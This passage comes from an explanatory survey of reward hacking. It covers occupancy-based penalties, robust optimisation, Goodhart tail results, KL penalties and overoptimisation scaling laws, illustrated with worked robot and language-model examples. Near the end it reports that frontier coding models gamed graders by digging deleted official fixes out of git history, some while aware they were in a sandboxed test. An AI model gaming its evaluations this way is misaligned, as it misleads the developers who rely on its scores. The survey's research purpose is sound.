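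The theorem does not guarantee an improvement. If the reference robot never waited when charged, no allowed policy would have a positive guaranteed gain, and the penalised optimiser would leave the robot's behaviour unchanged. For every correlation r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards but the bound cannot rise above zero. For every such r, they also construct an environment where maximising the bound gives the policy with the highest true reward, so the correlation alone does not determine how much a designer can safely gain.

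### Why the penalty uses visit counts

Developers of language models already penalise distance from a reference policy. They normally measure it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states the new policy visits. This penalty differs from Laidlaw and colleagues' in two ways.

Small changes in action probabilities can add up to a large change in where an agent spends its time. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 starts in a good state and has a 1 percent chance at each step of moving permanently to a bad one. It spends 50 percent of its discounted time in the good state. If the chance of leaving doubles to 2 percent, this falls to 34 percent. The average chi-squared divergence between the two policies' action probabilities is about 0.003, but the divergence between their visit distributions is 0.11. As the discount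 factor approaches 1 and the chances of leaving shrink correspondingly, the first divergence tends to zero while the second stays near 0.11.

Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar environment to prove that penalties on action probabilities cannot guarantee safety in general. The result covers any increasing function of a broad family of divergences, including KL and chi-squared. For each penalty, they construct an environment with an r-correlated proxy where some policy improves the penalised objective but has a lower true return than the reference policy.

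The two penalties also grow at different rates. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio μ_π/μ_ref over the new policy's visits, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. When the robot switches to always searching, its share of time searching on a low battery rises 288-fold. The logarithm of 288 is 5.7, so a KL penalty barely reflects how extreme the change is. KL penalties can also fail when the proxy's errors have heavy tails.

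Ordinary RLHF treats a prompt as a state and a whole response as a single action that ends the episode. How often the model visits each state and action then depends only on its response probabilities, so penalising divergence in either has the same effect. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this also holds for KL divergence when each word is a separate action, because only one sequence of words leads to each partial text. They expect the two penalties to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

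### Results in five environments

Visit counts are hard to compute in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues' method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), trains a second network to distinguish the current policy's visits from those of the reference policy. The network's output estimates the logarithm of μ_π/μ_ref, and the method turns this into a penalty on each step's reward. ORPO alternates between training the network and training the policy.

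They tested it on simulations of traffic control, pandemic lockdowns and insulin treatment, on a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, and on a language model. In the traffic task, cars that maximise average speed block a motorway slip road. Motorway traffic then never has to slow down, but the cars stuck behind them on the slip road never arrive. The tomato robot's proxy rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered. For the language model, a small reward model served as the proxy and a much larger one stood in for the true reward. The table gives median true returns over five runs.

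| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on action probabilities | Chi-squared penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
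| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

All five proxies correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, yet optimising any of them without a penalty did worse than the reference policy. Penalising visits helped most in the insulin task, where a small change in dosing can gradually move a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In the pandemic task, it closed only about a ninth of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. For the language model, the chi-squared penalty's main advantage was reliability. In a separate comparison judged by another language model, one of the five KL-penalised models won only 12 percent of the time against the reference model, while every model with a chi-squared penalty won at least 52 percent.

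These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose by looking at the true return. A designer who cannot measure the true return cannot choose the strength this way and could do much worse. In the traffic task, using a quarter of the best strength lowered the score from −1.15 to −54 thousand.

A penalty also keeps the policy close to the reference policy, which may be poor. In the four simulations, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' repair method outperformed the best of these penalties, and they conclude that their reference policies were not good enough for any of the penalties to work well. Their method uses the reference policy only as a comparison for the judge, so even a bad one can be useful.

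### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask for the best policy when the true reward could be *any* reward with a given correlation. Let 𝓡 be the set of rewards that have correlation r with the proxy over the reference policy's visits, along with a fixed mean M and standard deviation V. Their objective is

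maximise over π the minimum over R in 𝓡 of A_R(π).

The minimum has an exact formula. If p is the proxy gain in standard deviations, (A_P(π) − A_P(π_ref)) ÷ σ_P, then the worst reward in 𝓡 gives

M + V × [rp − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)].

Changing M or V does not change which policy is best, so the designer can find that policy without knowing either. The formula resembles Laidlaw and colleagues' bound but is never looser, because it is the exact minimum over the set. For the robot that always searches, the formula gives a true return of −8.0, which is the robot's actual return. The office manager's true reward is therefore the worst for that policy among all rewards with the same correlation, mean and standard deviation. For the robot trained on the penalised proxy, the formula raises the guaranteed return only from 4.50 to 4.54, and the policy that maximises the formula is almost the same.

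The differences are bigger in larger environments. Liu and colleagues used the same five environments, but their reference policies score differently, so their numbers can be compared only with each other. "Worst case" below is the average reward from the formula, measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's mean, and it excludes actions the reference policy never takes.

| Environment | Reference, true | ORPO, true | Max-min, true | ORPO, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
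|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min policy has a better worst case than ORPO's policy in all five environments, as expected, since it optimises for the worst case. Its true return is also higher than the reference policy's in all five, but higher than ORPO's in only two. For the true rewards in these benchmarks, robustness was therefore as likely to lower the true return as to raise it.

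A worst case of −5.3 million standard deviations is implausible as a description of what anyone might want. It arises because correlation hardly limits the reward of an action that the reference policy almost never takes. To exclude such rewards, Liu and colleagues also study a version in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. A designer can see from the worst-case weights which features the policy neglects. In the pandemic task, this version had the best true return, −9.9. But it relies on a complete list of features, which the designer in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model lacks. When Liu and colleagues added features of the true reward that were missing during training, this version's worst case got worse in both the traffic and pandemic tasks.

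Either version needs the proxy, a reference policy and the value of r. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst case, but the worst case is computed with r, so policies trained with different values were judged by different tests. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. In the traffic task, the true return was −1,337 with r set to 0.9 and −1,428 with r set to 0.1, both well below the reference policy's. A low r should in theory hold the policy close to the reference policy, so the failure at 0.1 probably comes from errors in estimating the visits or in training.

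Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a sample of the reference policy's actions, labelled with their true rewards, and using the lower end of a confidence interval. However, a sample is most likely to miss rare actions with large errors, which matter most to the bound. In the can-collecting example, the reference robot spends only 0.3 percent of its time searching on a low battery, so a random sample of 100 visits would include no such search 73 percent of the time. The two rewards would then agree perfectly in the sample, and the estimate of r would be exactly 1. At that value the penalty disappears, and the optimiser always searches.

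### Reversals larger than ε

A more direct way to relax strict hackability is to ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for errors in an agent's model of its environment. Two transition models are ε-exploitable if, for some policies π and π′, π is better than π′ by more than ε under one model and worse by more than ε under the other. Setting ε to 0 recovers the strict definition.

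This tolerance allows a positive result. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions for any action in any state. (Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that the models give to any set of next states.) The paper defines the safe horizon as

H(ε, δ) = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)],

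and proves that the models are not ε-exploitable on any policy set if 1/(1 − discount factor) is at most H.

The proof uses a known bound on the difference between a policy's returns in the two models. For a horizon of h = 1/(1 − discount factor), the bound is B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ). If two policies form a reversal larger than ε, adding the two inequalities that define the reversal shows that the differences for those policies total more than 2ε. Each difference is at most B, so B must exceed ε. The safe horizon is the value of h at which B equals ε. The paper also gives a two-state environment in which the reversal is exactly B, so longer horizons are not safe in general.

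If δ is 0.01, a designer who tolerates reversals of up to 1 can plan over a horizon of 11 steps. Extending the horizon to 101 steps requires a model a hundred times as accurate, with a δ of 0.0001. The paper also gives a simpler rule, that no reversal is larger than ε if the horizon is below √(ε/δ).

The paper states this definition only for transition models, but it extends directly to rewards. Two rewards are ε-hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. Adding the inequalities as before shows that no reversal can exceed half the difference between the proxy's largest and smallest errors in return across all policies. If the proxy's error on a single step always lies in an interval of width c, no reversal can exceed c/(2(1 − discount factor)). This limit grows in proportion to the horizon, whereas the limit for transition models can grow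 with its square, because a wrong prediction about the next state also affects all later steps.

For the can-collecting robot, c is 2 and the limit is 10. The largest actual reversal is 9. A robot that waits most of the time and recharges after each search can have a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 1, while a robot that always searches has a true return of −8 and a proxy return of 10.

### The same proxies under each definition

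The table below applies the definitions to proxies from earlier examples, assuming that policies can randomise. The can-collecting robot has the reference policy described above. The cleaning robot's reference policy tosses a coin to decide whether to clean each room, which gives it a true return of 1.5 when the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. Where several policies maximise the proxy, the table gives the lowest true return among them.

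| Proxy | Strictly hackable? | Correlation | True return after optimising (reference policy) | Hackable by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition? | Largest reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cans, true rescue penalty 2 | Yes | 0.97 | −8 (3.4) | Yes | 9 |
| Cans, true rescue penalty 0.53 | Yes | 0.998 | 5.2 (3.5) | No | 1.65 |
| Rooms, [1, 1, 0.99] | Yes | 0.99999 | 3 (1.5) | No | 0.005 |
| Rooms, [1, 1, 0] | Yes | 0.82 | 2 (1.5) | No | 0.5 |
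| Rooms, [1, 0, 0] | Yes | 0.58 | 1 (1.5) | Yes | 1 |
| Rooms, [−1, −1, −1] | Yes | −1 | 0 (1.5) | Not a proxy | 3 |

The strict definition does not distinguish between these cases. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition gives the most useful labels, but the labels depend on the reference policy. If the can-collecting robot already recharged on time, the proxy in the second row would count as hackable, because optimising it would lower the true return by 0.03. A designer with a very bad reference policy could call almost any positively correlated proxy safe.

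The largest reversal can be calculated without a reference policy, but it is a poor guide to how much loss optimisation causes. In the second row, the optimiser can cause at most that tiny loss, yet the largest reversal is 1.65. That figure comes from comparing the robot that recharges on time with one that follows the always-search policy 69 percent of the time and otherwise waits for ever, and an optimiser with this proxy would not stop at either policy.

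The definitions also require different knowledge of the true reward. To rule out a strict reversal, a designer must know how the true reward ranks every pair of policies. To rule out a reversal larger than ε, the designer needs only a limit on the proxy's error, but that limit must hold for every action in every state, including those nobody has observed. The correlation is the easiest of these quantities to measure because it can be estimated from the reference policy's behaviour alone. To learn whether the proxy was hacked, however, the designer must also compare the true returns of the optimised and reference policies. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound can replace that comparison only if the estimate of r is right and the optimised policy avoids actions that the reference policy never takes.

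## How the true reward changes as the proxy is optimised harder

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition compares the reference policy with one that fully maximises the proxy. Training passes through many policies between these two, and the true return often rises before it falls. This pattern has a geometric explanation, based on the limits on how an agent can divide its time, and a statistical one, based on the errors in the highest proxy scores.

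### A path that turns at a boundary

The can-collecting robot's possible visit counts fill a triangle whose corners are its three deterministic policies: always waiting, recharging on time and always searching. In a larger environment, the visit counts fill a polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon, and its corners are again deterministic policies. Each reward rises in one fixed direction across the polytope.

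Karwowski and colleagues model training as steepest ascent. A policy that starts inside the polytope moves straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches a boundary, where the probability of some action has fallen to zero. It then follows the boundary in whichever permitted direction raises the proxy return fastest.

How the true return changes depends on the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward, measured after removing any part of either reward that gives every policy the same return. If the angle is 0, the two rewards rank all policies identically. If it is less than 90 degrees, the true return rises until the optimisation path first turns, after which it may rise or fall.

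Suppose a rescue takes 0.9 off the true reward, so that searching on a low battery is worth only 0.1 to the office manager, while the proxy reward for it is still 1. The angle between the two rewards is then 77 degrees. If the robot starts by choosing at random between its two actions in each state, steepest ascent changes its visit counts as follows.

| Stage | Wait, charged | Search, charged | Recharge, low | Search, low | True return | Proxy return |
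|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.98 | 5 |
| Boundary | 0 | 2.89 | 2.11 | 5 | 3.39 | 7.89 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1.9 | 10 |

At first, the robot mostly gives up waiting, which earned nothing, so both returns rise. Once it no longer waits, it can search more on a low battery only by recharging less, and the true return falls. With the original rescue penalty of 2, the angle is 124 degrees, and the true return falls from the first step along the same path.

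Karwowski and colleagues also show why the danger grows as the proxy is optimised harder. At every turn, the path bends further from the direction in which the proxy would rise fastest, so the proxy return increases less per unit of distance. For the robot, this rate of increase drops to 58 percent of its initial value after the turn. The further the path bends from the proxy's direction, the less one can infer about the true reward from a gain in the proxy.

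One experiment measured how often the true return falls in grid worlds, trees and random environments with up to 512 states. Each environment had two randomly drawn rewards. One served as the true reward, and mixing the two in different proportions gave ten proxies. Optimisation pressure then increased from a nearly random policy to the best policy for the proxy. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, the true return ended below its peak. Falls were rarer when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small. The percentage depends on how the rewards were drawn, so it does not estimate how often a designer's proxy would fail, but it does show that the effect can occur without a specially constructed example.

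### When to stop

A designer who knows that the angle between the rewards is at most θ can stop before the true return falls. The rule is to stop as soon as

proxy return gained per unit of distance < sin θ × (the steepest slope of the proxy).

If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, the proxy rises at cos φ times its steepest slope. If the true reward's direction is at an angle θ from the proxy's, the angle between the true reward's direction and the step can be as large as φ + θ. The step can therefore lower the true reward exactly when φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is equivalent to cos φ being less than sin θ.

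After the robot's turn, cos φ is 0.58, which is less than the sine of 77 degrees (0.97), so the rule stops the robot at the boundary. The true return there is 3.39, the highest on its path but still far below the 5.26 of a robot that recharges on time.

The rule is cautious, because it stops when *any* reward within the angle would fall. Suppose that the rescue penalty is really 0.3, which makes the angle 16 degrees, but the designer can only be sure that it is below 40. The rule still stops the robot at the boundary, where its true return is 6.4. It would have reached 7.3 by continuing. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. (The comparison in the paper's pseudocode is the wrong way round, although the theorem states it correctly.)

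If the designer's limit on the angle is too low, the rule may not stop optimisation in time, and the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a sample of expert judgements. The sample must include the rare actions on which the rewards differ most, a difficulty that Liu and colleagues also faced with correlation.

### The goal plus an error

The statistical explanation depends only on which options score highest, not on how the optimiser reaches them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) writes the proxy as the goal plus an error, and models optimisation as discarding every option whose proxy score is below some threshold. An option can pass a high threshold because it is good or because its error is large. Which is more likely depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the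 probability of an error shrinks as its size grows. The tail is light if this probability shrinks at least as fast as some exponential function, and heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as it does when doubling the size of an error makes it eight times rarer.

Suppose half of a language model's answers are correct, with a goal value of 1, and half are wrong, with a value of 0. A grader scores each answer as its goal value plus an independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table compares a light-tailed error, drawn from the normal distribution, with a heavy-tailed one, drawn from a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

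| Minimum proxy score | Correct answers, light-tailed error | Correct answers, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 76% | 85% |
| 2 | 87% | 82% |
| 3 | 94% | 75% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 58% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 50.8% |

To score above 5, a correct answer needs an error above 4 and a wrong one needs an error above 5. With the normal distribution, an error above 4 is 110 times as likely as one above 5, so nearly all the answers that score above 5 are correct. With the heavy tail, it is only 1.9 times as likely. This ratio falls to 1.03 at a threshold of 100, where a high score is almost no evidence that an answer is correct.

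In the heavy-tailed case, the true reward follows the familiar curve, rising at first and then falling back to its starting level of 50 percent, which is what the designer would get by choosing answers at random. Optimisation therefore doesn't leave the answers worse than they were at the start.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out several other combinations in which the error is independent of the goal.

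- If the goal is bounded and the error has an exponential tail, the average goal rises to a plateau and stays there. (They treat the variance of a uniform goal as 1 instead of 1/12, so their constants for this case are wrong, but the plateau is real.)
- If the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, the average goal rises and then returns to its starting value, as in the table.
- If both follow power laws, the heavier tail wins. A goal with the heavier tail becomes almost perfectly correlated with the proxy among the top scores.

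For power-law errors, a suggested rough limit on how selective a designer should be depends on the proxy's correlation with the goal. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting a smaller share than about the top half of the options becomes risky. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

### Errors that depend on the goal

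Optimisation can leave the designer worse off than at the start if the worst options have the largest errors. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, with a goal value of −10, and only these answers have heavy-tailed errors. The average goal value is 0.49 across all answers and 0.95 among those that score above 5, but it falls to −1.9 among those above 6 and −9.9 among those above 7. Fewer than one answer in a million scores above 6, so a designer who optimised by choosing among a few thousand answers would see only the improvement.

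In this example the average can never fall below −10, because no answer is worse than that. The average can fall without limit only if the available options get worse without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this can happen by constructing a goal with no lowest value and an error whose tail becomes heavier as the goal gets worse. The error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal, so a designer could not detect the problem from either. As the threshold rises, the surviving options come from worse and worse levels, and the average goal tends to minus infinity. The size of the loss depends on how bad the available options are, as it does with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's floors.

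Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, separate four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays correlated with the goal, which reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation disappears, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | The average goal stays below its maximum |
| Strong | The average goal falls to its minimum |

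The 2024 paper uses "strong" differently, for any case in which further optimisation lowers the goal. Even in the newer sense, the loss can be small. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal is never negative and averages 1 before optimisation, and large errors occur mostly when the goal is close to 0. With one choice of their constants, the goal averages about 0.0025 among options that score above 20, which is almost its minimum but still a loss of less than 1.

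Dependence between the goal and the error is not always harmful. If the two are jointly normal and the proxy correlates positively with the goal, then by Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula the average goal rises without limit as the threshold rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive correlation. If the correlation is negative, the average goal falls without limit by the same formula, but such a proxy is bad from the start, so the goal would not rise before falling.

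El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation system that adapts to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The designer's test underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the test score correlates with the user's real satisfaction at 0.8, but the version with the highest test score produces a satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the version that satisfies the user most. They use this to illustrate how feedback between an algorithm and its users can produce heavy-tailed errors, and don't present it as evidence about real systems.

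### What a KL penalty can prevent

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that developers cannot rely on the usual KL penalty if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy. In that case, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

A policy can raise the average proxy reward by very rarely giving responses with enormous scores. The table shows the KL divergence of two policies that each raise the average by about 10. A response from the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case.

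| How the policy gains 10 points | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 1,000 in one response out of 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| A score of 1,000,000 in one response out of 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10 |

With a light tail, scores of a million are so improbable that making them even slightly common incurs a large penalty, whereas with a heavy tail the penalty is close to zero.

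The second policy behaves exactly like the reference policy in 99,999 of 100,000 responses, so its true utility is almost the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic because all the apparent improvement is false, but they prove only that utility ends no higher than it began. The rare high-scoring responses would have to do enormous damage for average utility to fall well below its starting value.

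They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises utility without limit. This can fail if the error depends on utility. Suppose utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exactly right for responses with a utability above 1 or below −1 but has normal errors with a variance of 4 for those in between. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, yet the highest proxy scores go mostly to responses in the middle range with large positive errors. As the minimum proxy score for selecting a response rises, average utility tends to 1 instead of growing without limit.

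Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. The scores of 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, and a search for high-scoring strings of tokens found none that would let a policy gain much reward at a small KL divergence. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in reward. Limiting the reward rules out the problem, but they warn that clipping can misrepresent the goal, for example by making a stock-trading agent ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

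If reward models have light tails, something other than heavy tails must usually cause the fall in true reward that experimenters observe. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely cause is dependence, meaning that responses that exploit the reward model's errors also tend to be bad.

### Early experiments

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt plotted true reward against optimisation pressure. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and an Atari game) and trained policies of different sizes on each proxy. Larger policies got lower true reward on five of the nine proxies. On four of those five, true reward fell suddenly at a certain size, as the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. In the traffic task, small networks learned to merge cars onto the motorway with little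 disruption, while larger ones learned to stop the cars on the slip road.

The geometric account may explain such jumps. The best policy for a proxy is at a corner of the polytope, and a small change in circumstances can make a distant corner the best one. A trend fitted to the smaller policies would not predict this jump.

Pan and colleagues designed all nine proxies to be faulty, so five out of nine does not estimate how often proxies fail. The count also depends on what they varied. One Atari proxy, which gives too little weight to smooth movement, is not among the five because making the network larger did not lower the true reward. Training for longer did lower it, after an initial rise.

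In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences. They then measured the gold score as they optimised language models against each proxy. The gold score rose and then fell, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-N sampling. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller policies, and their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence.

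For reinforcement learning, the curve follows a simple formula. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, then

change in gold score = d × (α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The score peaks when log d = α/β − 1 and is back at its starting value when log d = α/β. The KL divergence there is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. Beyond that point the formula falls without limit, but a formula fitted to a finite range of experiments is no evidence of an unlimited loss.

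*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the same formula to methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula fits the policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Overoptimisation therefore still occurs in these methods. Correcting for length did not prevent it and may have made it worse.

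### Moving the peak

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varies the number of preference comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and chooses the best N for each reward model, up to 8,192. The highest gold score grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to that quantity, 500 times as much data would raise the highest score by only about 40 percent. The logarithm alone fits almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but the returns on extra data diminish quickly in either case.

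*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses best-of-N sampling. It ranks each response by its proxy percentile among the reference policy's responses. The best of N responses has an average percentile of N/(N + 1), which is 91 percent for ten responses and 99.9 percent for a thousand. As N grows, the result depends on a smaller and smaller share of responses, those with the highest proxy rewards.

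The theorem behind the claim that reward hacking is inevitable allows four shapes for the true reward as the proxy is optimised harder: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. It rises and then falls when true reward increases with the proxy at low proxy values and decreases at high ones. A particular proxy need not produce this pattern.

The theorem also states that the curve has at most one turning point, which is false in general. Suppose true reward is 1 for responses between the 80th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward and between the 99th and 99.5th, and 0 otherwise. Average true reward rises to 0.30 at N = 7, falls to 0.16 at N = 35, rises again to 0.25 at N = 138 and then falls towards zero. The proof fails because it applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with N. The claim does hold if true reward has a single peak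 along the proxy's range. Unless that is known, a designer who stops increasing N when average true reward first falls can't be sure of having found the best N.

Khalaf and colleagues propose choosing N by scoring a sample of responses with both the proxy and the true reward. They also recommend a softer version of best-of-N, which picks one of the N responses at random but favours those with higher scores. In one test, they reversed the relation between proxy and true reward for the top 5 percent of responses. The softer method, tuned on such a sample, gave about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

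This method and the early-stopping rule both need information about the true reward. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and call for a limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI. Their argument is persuasive where no measure of the true reward is available, but where a costly but reliable one exists, Khalaf and colleagues' method can estimate the peak before deployment. Maier and colleagues also suggest that a strong Goodhart effect, possibly with unlimited harm, is the plausible default. The tail results do not support this, because the outcome in those results depends on properties of the error that nobody has measured for general-purpose systems.

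### Averaging several reward models

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) studies the same ideal optimiser that Shapira and colleagues used to study sycophancy. With a KL penalty of strength λ, a one-point overestimate in the proxy multiplies a response's weight by exp(1/λ). This factor is 2.7 when λ is 1, 148 when λ is 0.2 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

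One conclusion in the literature is that the gap between optimising the gold reward and optimising a proxy grows exponentially with the error and with 1/λ. This is true of the weights, but if the gold reward is bounded, the loss in gold reward cannot grow exponentially for long, because it can never exceed the difference in gold reward between the best and worst responses.

Averaging several reward models reduces the errors they do not share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, for bounded rewards, the expected gold reward after optimising an average of n models approaches a limit at a rate of 1/√n. If the models' errors cancel out on average, the limit is what optimising the gold reward directly would achieve. Otherwise, it is what optimising their shared mistakes would achieve. Averaging sixteen models with independent errors of 0.4 reduces the error to about 0.1, but if all sixteen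 overrate long answers by 0.4, their average does too. Developers often build such models from the same base model, so the models are likely to share mistakes.

The paper's experiments concern how efficiently methods increase reward, not reward hacking. At each KL divergence, best-of-N came close to the highest reward any method could achieve, while three common training methods fell well short. A weaker optimiser may therefore look safer only because it has optimised the proxy less.

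### Coding models that find the answer

Current models exploit flaws in real graders as well as in simulations. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes a search for hard tasks that turned into an investigation of frontier coding models. When the researchers read the models' work on those tasks, they found that the models tended to find the existing answer instead of working it out. If no ordinary reference to the answer was available, models searched the storage of git, the system programmers use to track versions of code, and recovered deleted or hidden versions, which often contained the official fix. The models differed in whether they did this, how often, and how far they went. Some did it even though they recognised that they were in a sandboxed test.

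Wang and colleagues describe reward hacking as an escalation from exploiting superficial features, such as length, to interfering with the tests and tools that produce the score. Searching for a stored solution lies towards the far end of that scale and takes considerable skill, which fits Pan and colleagues' finding that more capable policies find exploits that weaker ones miss. However, comparing the models does not show how the true reward changes with optimisation, because they also differ in many other ways. The loss of true reward is also harder to define than in a simulation. A copied fix may work perfectly, but a developer who rewards it learns little about whether the model can program and may teach the model to look for existing answers.

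### Reversals on the path and the size of the loss

Skalse and colleagues proved that reversals exist but left open whether an optimiser would reach them. These experiments show that optimisers often do, since a falling stretch of any of these curves is a series of reversals. However, the existence of a reversal only weakly predicts that the true return will fall. Almost every pair of rewards that Karwowski and colleagues drew must have been hackable in the strict sense, yet the true return ended below its peak in fewer than one case in five.

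The losses in these experiments are all finite. Karwowski and colleagues rescale every return to lie between 0 and 1, and the other experiments cover a limited range of policies and optimisation pressure. The results therefore neither confirm nor contradict Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which concerns a series of environments in which the lowest possible value of an omitted feature keeps decreasing. A test of the theorem would run the same optimiser on the same proxy in each of these environments. Pan and colleagues' pandemic task would suit such a test because its proxy omits political cost, but they varied the policy and kept the environment's worst case fixed.

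## How bad the outcome can be and what a safe proxy would have to contain

Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible performance, so it does not show whether the policy did any harm. Marklund and colleagues therefore object to measuring everything from that optimum. They instead use two reference points, one for a world without the agent and one for a world unrelated to what people want.

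### Baseline value and orthogonal value

Theorists sometimes measure performance from the worst possible instead of the best. But the worst is what a capable agent would achieve if it were trying to do damage, and the usual worry about misspecified rewards is that an agent does damage as a side effect. Marklund and colleagues compare this to cutting down a rainforest. The people who do it do not mean to harm the animals, and the result is terrible for them but still much better than deliberate torture.

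The first of their own reference points is the **baseline value**, the expected true return if the designer deploys no agent. An agent whose expected true return is below this value is harmful. In the can-collecting robot's office, the baseline value is 0. A robot with a return of 2 would be worse than the cautious reference robot, whose return is 3.4, but the office would still be better off with it than with no robot. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition uses only the reference policy, so it does not distinguish agents that are harmful from those that are merely worse than the reference.

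Performance can fall below the baseline without catastrophe, as when a robot knocks over a vase. To measure how bad an outcome is, Marklund and colleagues add the **orthogonal value**, the expected true return of a sequence of states that is statistically independent of the true reward and has the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can specify. The world normally suits people quite well because they have shaped it, continue to improve it, and evolved to want things it already contained, such as oxygen. The orthogonal value excludes these advantages.

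Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for a degree η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ baseline value − η × (baseline value − orthogonal value).

All these values are averages over the designer's uncertainty about the true reward. The theory treats this reward as random because the designer has not yet written it down, although in principle they could with enough time.

### A grid and a city

The first worked example is a 48 by 48 grid whose opposite edges join. The true reward is close to 1 near one square and close to −1 near another, and it fades to zero within about a dozen squares of each. The designer does not know where either square is. People have already brought the world fairly close to the good square, and without an agent they move it one square closer with probability 0.8 at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting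 position and 3.7 from later improvements. The orthogonal value is 0, because a path unrelated to the two squares is as likely to pass near one as the other.

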